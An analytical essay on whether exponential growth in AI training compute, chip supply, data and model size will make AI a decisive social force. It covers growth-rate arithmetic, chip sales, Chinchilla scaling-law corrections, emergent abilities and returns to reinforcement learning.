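# Does exponential growth in AI compute, data and model size mean that AI will become a decisive force in society?

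## The argument from exponential growth and the steps it takes

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as writing, programming or recognising objects in photographs. Its dominant method since about 2010 has been deep learning. Engineers set up a large network of simple calculations, run many examples through it, and let an automatic procedure adjust the network until its outputs fit the examples. Companies have applied this method with ever larger computers, datasets and networks, and the resulting systems have improved a great deal. The best known is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022.

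Many forecasts of AI's importance extend that record into the future. The reasoning is that more resources make better AI, so AI will come to shape economies and politics more than almost anything else. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps, although the reasoning sounds like a single thought.

1. The inputs to AI (computing power, data, model size and the money behind them) grow exponentially and will go on doing so.
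2. The ability of AI systems, as tests measure it, rises predictably with the inputs.
3. Measured ability becomes real use: people and organisations hand AI systems work that matters.
4. Real use on that scale makes AI decisive, meaning that it determines major economic or political outcomes.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. Companies could go on building data centres while the systems inside them stopped improving. Systems could pass every test and still be too unreliable, or fit too badly into a hospital's routines, for anyone to depend on them. And a tool can sit on every desk without moving growth rates or elections very much. The odds also multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 per cent. (The 80 is only an illustration.)

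*AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, made an early version of the argument. It found that the computing behind the largest AI systems was growing exponentially, and it urged policymakers to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time. The boldest version is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The most careful version is *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group known for its data on AI trends. It forecasts that the main inputs to AI will keep growing exponentially to 2030.

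The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they liken AI to electricity and reject treating it as "a separate species". They expect its effects to come slowly even if its abilities advance fast.

### Exponential growth and the units of AI

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it grows by a factor g every year, a starting amount N becomes N × g^t after t years, and the time it takes to double stays constant:

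doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of g = 2^(12/T) a year. The computing that goes into leading AI models has recently grown roughly 4.5 times a year, which means it doubles about every 12 × ln 2 / ln 4.5 = 5.5 months. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a factor of only 1.4 a year. At these rates, the number of transistors would grow not quite sixfold in five years, and AI computing more than 1,800-fold. Small errors in the rate also compound. Five years at 4 times a year give a factor of 1,024, and five years at 5 times a year give 3,125.

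Forecasters usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by ten, because an exponential trend then appears as a straight line. Aschenbrenner is referring to this kind of plot when he says his forecast only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph". But the line doesn't show when the trend will end, because an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, looks the same in its early stretch.

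The argument also depends on what is doubling. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months, and concludes that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, but the finding measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for the task. A system that can finish a 1,000-hour job when its predecessor could manage only a one-hour job is not 1,000 times as capable in any ordinary sense. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend carries over to real-world tasks.

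The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, in operations per second.) GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to estimates that Aschenbrenner reproduces.

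Developers often keep such totals to themselves, so analysts estimate them. Amodei and Hernandez describe two methods. The first counts operations from the design of the network. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, used 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions to process each image. They double this number because each pair is two operations, and triple it because learning from an image takes about three times as much work as processing it. Multiplying by the 1.2 million images and the 90 passes through the whole set gives a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The second method uses the chips' speed and running time. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, and assuming they ran at a third of their top speed again gives about 5 × 10^17. The two methods don't always agree so closely, and Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or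 three. That margin hardly matters when measuring growth of many thousandfold, but it matters a lot when comparing two rival models from the same year.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Developers measure a language model's training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens. A standard network uses all its parameters to process each token, so training compute rises with the product of model size and data and is a convenient summary of both. Analysts also use the term "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations raises effective compute tenfold.

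Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. Every question to a chatbot uses some, so the third step of the argument, real use, depends on having enough of it. It also affects ability, because "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, get better results by using more operations on each question. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to be roughly comparable to its training compute.

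### Extrapolation as the baseline, and its limits

Epoch AI looks at how each input has grown, investigates the causes, and assumes that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it won't. Forecasters in other fields commonly start the same way. Exponential growth in particular is plausible because it arises whenever a quantity grows in proportion to its current size, as investments and economies tend to. Epoch AI points out that anyone who had extended the trend in training compute in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one input over four years and tests only the first step of the argument.

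In its report, Epoch AI treats compute as the bottleneck on AI progress. On this view, better algorithms matter mostly because they let developers use more compute effectively, and data is less of a constraint because developers can generate some of it with computers. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty, and that abilities could improve faster than it forecasts if compute is not the bottleneck. It forecasts abilities from compute using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known scoring. Once models begin to make progress on a benchmark, more compute usually brings more progress.

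That last condition restricts the method severely. Where models still score no better than guesswork, there is no trend to extend, so nobody can tell how much more compute it will take before they improve. Epoch AI therefore says that scaling trends do not allow "predicting when we have general intelligence". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. Epoch argues that existing benchmarks may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI, so a model could solve every benchmark and still fall short of AGI. It also says it is unclear whether more compute will fix the weaknesses of current systems. In 2025 the report listed poor reliability, trouble with taking consequential actions in the real world, and trouble with using long documents to solve hard problems. Epoch could not tell which of these were really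 the same problem.

Reasoning models illustrate the difficulty. They depended on a new use of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, and they brought sudden gains on several benchmarks. Epoch AI can fairly reply that many researchers had predicted something similar, and that the method only worked once models were large enough. But it grants that such breakthroughs are inherently hard to predict.

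The remaining forecast is a minimum, which assumes only that AI will keep improving at the tasks where it is already improving. Even this could be too high, because benchmarks may represent real work poorly and developers may tune models to the tests. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems but responds that past benchmarks had the same flaws, and models still became more capable as their scores rose.

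### Breaks in the chain, and ways around it

Much of the disagreement about AI forecasts arises because people are predicting different steps. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when an ability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society starts to change measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and researchers checked it.

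Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into more steps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan separates new methods from the products that companies build on them, and early adoption from the wider adaptation that follows. He notes that a test of a model does not show whether a product is useful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply only with GPT-5, when OpenAI brought this existing ability to more users by having ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

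Narayanan and Kapoor's second example concerns the gap between AI's abilities and its effects on society. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of the following five years. By their account, his predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects did not even get the overall direction right, as he conceded. One forecaster is thin evidence, and the account comes from his opponents. Still, we would expect this pattern if the trends provide much more evidence about the first two steps than about the others.

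A failed step would defeat this argument without showing that AI is unimportant. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. An ability can matter before many people use it. Sarma and colleagues mention cybersecurity and biological research as fields where systems well short of AGI might pose serious risks. And even if growth in the inputs stopped tomorrow, society would still take years to adjust to existing systems.

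The steps are also not independent. Epoch AI expects investment to keep growing because the abilities it forecasts would be worth a lot of money, so the first step depends on the third. Investors who see little real use may stop paying for larger computers. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, so their spending is weaker confirmation of those forecasts than it looks.

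### Three readings of "decisive"

How much the argument has to prove depends on how its conclusion is read. On the mildest reading, AI becomes a major industry. Company accounts can be used to check this, and by 2025 it was very nearly established. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, according to a figure cited by Sarma and colleagues, and Epoch AI found that the revenue of leading AI developers was growing about threefold a year. These figures don't show whether the investment will be profitable, and an industry can be enormous without having much influence on the rest of society.

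A stronger claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, with uses in nearly every sector that change how each one works. The two camps are closer on this claim than their reputations suggest. Epoch AI expects AI to be at least as important as the internet by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of sceptics and expect profound effects, but they mainly dispute the speed. Establishing the claim requires evidence of productivity gains across many sectors and of firms that have reorganised their work around AI, which steep benchmark curves do not provide. Such evidence may take a long time to show up in statistics. Sarma and colleagues review research finding that productivity gains in American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, but they caution that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

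On the strongest reading of "decisive force", AI would multiply economic growth or take important outcomes out of human control. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI, coined "transformative AI" for systems that bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean that the economy would grow ten times as fast. Raising annual growth from 3 to 30 per cent, for example, would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

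O'Neill and colleagues compare published forecasts of such effects, which range from a marginal effect on world output, through a few per cent over a decade, to explosive growth and even human extinction. They attribute most of the gap to the high estimates' assumption that AGI will arrive and then improve itself, which most economists do not share. The low estimates also have a weakness, because they are based only on the abilities of models such as GPT-4, not on those of later models.

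In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi object that writers who foresee a total transformation treat AGI less as a technology than as a magical solvent for human institutions. This is a criticism of how the forecasters argue, and their forecasts could still be right. But to support the strongest reading, they would have to show that AI can replace most human labour, including research. They would also have to show either that laboratories, building sites, courts and parliaments would not hold back the effects, or that people would lose the power to overrule the systems. Growth curves for compute cannot establish any of this, and the most far-reaching forecasts depend on the arrival of AGI, which Epoch AI says its trends cannot date.

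## How fast compute, data and model size have grown

Exponential growth is best documented for training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. For the leading language models alone, it puts growth since 2020 at about 5 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Comparing AlexNet with Grok 4 gives a rough check. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012, while Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 by Epoch AI's estimate. That is a billionfold increase in 13 years, or about 4.9 times a year.

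### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The compute of a training run is a product of three factors:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × running time

Speed here means the speed the chips achieve in practice, which is well below their top speed. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too.

Epoch AI reports that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had reached 200,000 chips by February 2025. If Grok 4 was trained on that many chips for two months, it used 100,000 times as many as AlexNet, which used two, and trained for about 11 times as long as AlexNet's five to six days. Faster chips must then account for the remaining factor of roughly 900 in compute. That works out to yearly growth of 2.4 times in the number of chips, 1.2 times in training time and 1.7 times in chip speed. The chip count and training time for Grok 4 are guesses, but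 the number of chips would be the largest factor under any plausible values.

Epoch AI also finds that more chips explain most of the growth since 2018, though it ranks longer runs second and better chips third. By its figures, the power demand of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.1 a year and their total energy use by a factor of about 3, so their length must have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. This source of growth seems to be ending, as recent reports suggest that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Developers have good reason not to train for longer, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, can overtake a run that goes on too long.

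In data on the largest machines, better chips account for more of the growth. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, which means it has grown 2.5 times a year. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a summary of that research in the newsletter Superintelligence, puts the growth in the number of chips at 1.6 times a year. The speed of each chip must therefore have grown about 1.6 times a year too, so the two contribute about equally. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can also enlarge a training run by using more of a machine or by linking several data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

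Some of the gain in speed comes from lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Engineers trained AlexNet with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers now mostly use 16 bits and increasingly 8. Epoch AI's ranking does not separate this gain from other improvements in chips. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, even a complete move from 32 bits to 8 would explain only a factor of four out of the 900. New number formats have taken three to four years to spread, so the gains arrive in steps, and only a few halvings are left below 8 bits.

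Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a trend in which compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. It splits this growth into spending on hardware, computing power per dollar and running time. Spending on hardware for the largest training run grew by a factor of about 3 a year, and Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that computing power per dollar improved by a factor of 1.3 a year. Multiplied together, these give 3.9, which leaves a factor of about 1.2 for longer runs. On this split, too, most of the growth came from buying more hardware, so the trend depends far more on developers' budgets than on progress in chip design.

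### Better algorithms and effective compute

Algorithms have improved alongside the hardware, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines the two into a growth rate for effective compute. It multiplies the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar (1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3) to get 11.25 times a year, which it rounds down to 10.

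The factor of 3 is the least certain of these. It comes from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute later systems needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score. For language models, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months is equivalent to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. Genewein and colleagues cite a later estimate, based on many benchmarks combined, of about 6 a year. With 6 in place of 3, effective compute would grow by a factor of more than 22 a year, and the forecast for five years ahead would be 32 times higher.

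Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scores on a test of one skill and on a combination of many benchmarks may improve at different rates, and benchmark scores also reflect better training data and better methods of refining a model after its main training. The chosen level of performance also matters. On a related measure, Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

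Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, and they may not be. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. If so, a hardware slowdown would slow the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress. The yearly factor of 10 describes a decade in which all the inputs grew together, so it is weaker evidence about a period in which one of them stalls.

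### Datasets and parameters

The datasets used to train language models have grown about 2.7 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the growth in training compute came from larger models. The training compute of a standard language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the same doubling and tripling as in the AlexNet calculation. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and data 2.7 times, then N should grow about 1.7 times a year.

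Dataset size is becoming harder to define, however. Epoch AI reports an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started from only tens of millions of tokens of human-made material. The model generated trillions of tokens while working on those problems. A count of human text would show a tiny dataset, and a count of everything the model learned from would show an enormous one. (Whether developers will run short of human text is a separate matter.)

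Parameter counts have held up less well as a measure of scale. They worked when developers enlarged models and datasets together and every model used all its parameters all the time, but neither is true any more. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest of Meta's first Llama 3 models has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the formula, training it took more than twice as much compute.

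Many newer models also use a sparse design called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many alternative blocks of parameters and a small component selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Meta's largest Llama 3 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If N counts only the parameters used for each token, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the Llama model, even though DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.

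### Newer models without published totals

Training compute is the better measure, but even that has not risen with every release. Epoch AI's analysts inferred in 2025 that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. OpenAI has published neither total. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, and most of its compute went to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The analysts think OpenAI could at the time get more improvement for its money from reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and that competition left it little time to apply the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. A drop in compute between one company's releases can therefore reflect a change of method rather than the end of growth.

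The estimate that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year rests on models up to 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known training run. As of October 2026, there seem to be no public estimates of training compute for that year's closed frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Growth at 4.5 times a year from Grok 4's level would have brought the largest runs to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then, but only the companies know whether any run came close. The best evidence for 2026 is indirect and comes from the number of chips available worldwide for training.

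### Yearly additions and the installed stock

Chip supply is easier to track because manufacturers report their sales. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 2026.

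In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity companies add each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 the rate had been roughly 6 times a year, as developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

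Nine months earlier, in January, Epoch AI had given a rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted both rates to quarterly sales, so both measure growth in additions to computing capacity, although it presented the January rate as growth in total capacity. The January rate is higher because its period includes the surge of 2023.

The installed stock is the sum of all past additions, minus the chips that owners have retired. If additions grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. When growth in additions slows, growth in the stock takes a few years to slow to the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while that year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is one unit, companies added 2 units in 2025 and must have added about 0.74 in 2024, so the stock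 grew nearly fourfold in 2024. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, companies will add 5 units to the existing 3, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold. Another year of 2.5-fold growth in additions would lower the stock's growth to about 2.6-fold. Even if companies added only 2 units again in 2026, the stock would rise by two thirds.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold per quarter | about 6 times | 2023 |
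| Capacity sold per quarter | 3.3 times | since 2022, as of January 2026 |
| Capacity sold per quarter | about 2.5 times | since 2024, as of October 2026 |
| Capacity added in the whole year | 2.7 times | 2025 against 2024 |
| Installed stock | about 3 times | 2025 |
| Installed stock, as Epoch AI forecast in 2025 | 2.3 times | to 2030 |

These figures count sales, so they slightly overstate the number of chips in use. They also compare chips only by their top speed on 8-bit numbers, which can miss much of the growth in what the chips can do. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, but the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6 times.

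### One run's share of the world's chips

Training runs have thus been growing faster than the stock of chips they run on. This was possible because each run used only a small part of the stock, about 2.5 per cent according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. That figure is plausible, since a stock that tripled to 15 million units over 2025 would have reached about 9 million by mid-year, and 2.5 per cent of that is about 220,000, close to the size of Colossus 1.

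If runs grow 4.5 times a year and capacity 2.3 times, and runs stay equally long, the share after t years is

share = 2.5% × (4.5 / 2.3)^t

If the compute used in a single training run grows 4.5 times a year and the world's AI chip capacity grows 2.3 times a year, a run's share of that capacity would rise from one-fortieth to 100 per cent in ln 40 / ln (4.5 / 2.3) years, or about 5.5 years. It would take about 6.3 years if capacity grew 2.5 times a year, and about nine if capacity kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025.

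In practice, the limit would come much sooner. Developers have been using 60 to 80 per cent of their compute for inference, and each owns only a fraction of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a training run can use at most 10 per cent of capacity, the two growth rates become incompatible after little more than two years. Several companies also train large models at once. When Epoch AI added up all the training runs implied by its 2025 projections, the total power demand for 2030 was unreasonably high, so it lowered its assumptions about investment.

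A single company's computing power can grow faster than the total supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 also doesn't require growth to continue at the full rate of 4.5 times a year. It expects the largest models of that year to take about 10^29 FLOP, which is 200 times Grok 4's total. If capacity grows 2.3 times a year, it will increase about 42-fold between mid-2025 and the start of 2030, and such a run would use roughly 12 per cent of it, a very large but not absurd share for one model.

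Training compute cannot grow faster than the stock of chips indefinitely, though. Once the share of chips used by a single training run stops rising, the two can only grow at the same rate, unless developers accept longer runs. At the recent pace of chip sales, training compute would then grow about 2.5 times a year, or roughly 100 times over five years instead of 1,800.

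## What more compute buys: scaling laws and diminishing returns

If the compute used in the largest training runs soon grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year instead of 4.5, AI progress should slow. How much it slows depends on how much extra compute improves a model. Researchers have measured this most precisely for pretraining, where a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction gives a high loss and a confident right one gives a loss near zero. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69.

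### A formula for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in model size, dataset size and compute. Multiplying any one of these by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by only about 5 per cent. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it had to do so before the loss reached zero.

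Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built this flattening into their formula. They trained over 400 models and described the results with

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next.
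- A / N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B / D^β is the extra loss that comes from learning from only D tokens.

A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The two fractions add up to the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove.

The original constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original constants matched the data poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Their corrected version is

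L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The correction also removed a contradiction between the team's three methods. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would lower the total by just 4 per cent, but the effect compounds over a long text. A model with a loss lower by 0.08 per token would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 3,000 times as high.

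### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from fewer tokens. The best split makes the sum of the two fractions as small as possible. Substituting D = C / (6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At the best split, then, the two fractions keep a constant ratio, and both shrink at the same rate as compute C grows. Combined with C = 6ND, this means that N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into its fraction gives

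reducible loss ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ / (α + β)

The exponent γ is about 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute, which is roughly 90 times as much with the original constants and 50 times as much with the corrected ones.

| Growth of training compute | Years to halve, original fit | Years to halve, corrected fit |
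|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times a year | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times a year | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 times a year | 11.0 | 9.6 |

The last row shows what developers would get from better chips alone if their budgets stopped growing, based on Genewein and colleagues' estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year.

Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing inputs. On the corrected fit, the reducible loss falls by 24 per cent a year when compute grows 4.5-fold a year. It still falls, but more slowly, when compute grows less quickly, by 15 per cent a year at 2.5-fold growth and 7 per cent at 1.5-fold. If developers instead added the same amount of compute every year, reaching twice the starting level after one year and three times after two, the loss would fall by 12 per cent in the first year and by less than 2 per cent in the tenth.

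Better algorithms partly offset the slowdown. The table's figures are for unchanged methods. If better algorithms also triple the effectiveness of compute each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year at the recent pace and 4.5-fold a year when compute itself grows only 1.5-fold. Halving the reducible loss then takes 1.5 years in the fast case and 2.6 years in the slow one. But algorithmic progress may also slow when compute growth does.

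In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. On the corrected fit, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by slightly more than half, so each halving takes about one generation of GPT models. Users noticed a large improvement each time, but in most fields people would expect at least that much from 70 times the resources.

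Ord also calculates from Kaplan's power law that halving the total loss takes a million times the compute. This does not conflict with the factor of 50, which applies only to the reducible part. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's total loss could never halve, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of language. The millionfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much room for improvement is left.

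### Limits of the formula

The calculation assumes that developers increase model size and data together. If data stopped growing at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would still have a reducible loss of 0.075, nearly half of Chinchilla's. The benefit of more compute therefore depends partly on whether developers run out of text.

Developers also depart from the best split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The smallest of Meta's first Llama 3 models was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, its reducible loss would be about 0.2, higher than Chinchilla's even though its training took more compute. But it needs only about a ninth as much compute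 to process each token. A company with many users may accept that trade, so the loss of its released models can understate what its compute could achieve.

A greater uncertainty is that the experiments were far smaller than today's training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of training data. Even a run at both limits would have used only a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula with one that combines the effects of size and data differently. On one set of training runs, both formulas fit almost perfectly, but the new one's errors were only a third as large when extrapolated to bigger models. A good fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence about the exact exponent at the frontier. The general pattern of diminishing returns is much more certain than the figure of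 50.

### From loss to tasks

A model's average loss does not determine how well it writes programs or answers questions, which is what people use it for. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that had four times as many parameters but took the same compute to train. Chinchilla had the lower loss, and it scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and equally well in two, but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

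Predictions are hardest where an ability seems to appear suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks, such as adding long numbers, on which models scored no better than guesswork until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will answer correctly 0.6 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per token it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Per-token accuracy can therefore improve smoothly while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

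This explains some of the jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later studies and concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. Strict scoring is also often what matters in practice, because a program with one wrong line may not run. To predict when models will become useful for a task, a forecaster must find in advance a measure that improves smoothly and know what value of it is good enough.

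Researchers have tried to predict task results from the loss of smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that results closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Some of the other 61 per cent may still be predictable, since they could follow a different curve. A bigger problem for forecasting is that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. On some tasks, results get worse as models grow, or get worse before they improve.

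Loss predicts ability much better when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or the way they split text into tokens. But developers change their data from one generation to the next, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that different data can lead to different task results at the same compute. Loss is also an average, so it doesn't show where a model improved. Better guesses about common phrases may lower it as much as better guesses about the next step of a proof. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore predicts task results from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens.

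Scaling laws thus support the second step of the argument for ability in general far better than for any named task. They also leave open how fast ability grows, because there is no natural unit for it. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that exponential growth in effective compute produces linear growth in abilities, exponential growth or something in between. (Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are attempts to supply a unit.)

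### Returns to reinforcement learning

Since 2024 developers have put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, often on problems where a computer can check the answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published the most extensive measurements of that year. They described the share of problems a model solves with an S-shaped curve, which in slightly changed notation is

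P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, P₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and P_max is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If k is 1, going from half of the gain to 90 per cent takes nine times as much compute, and going from 90 to 99 per cent takes a further elevenfold increase.

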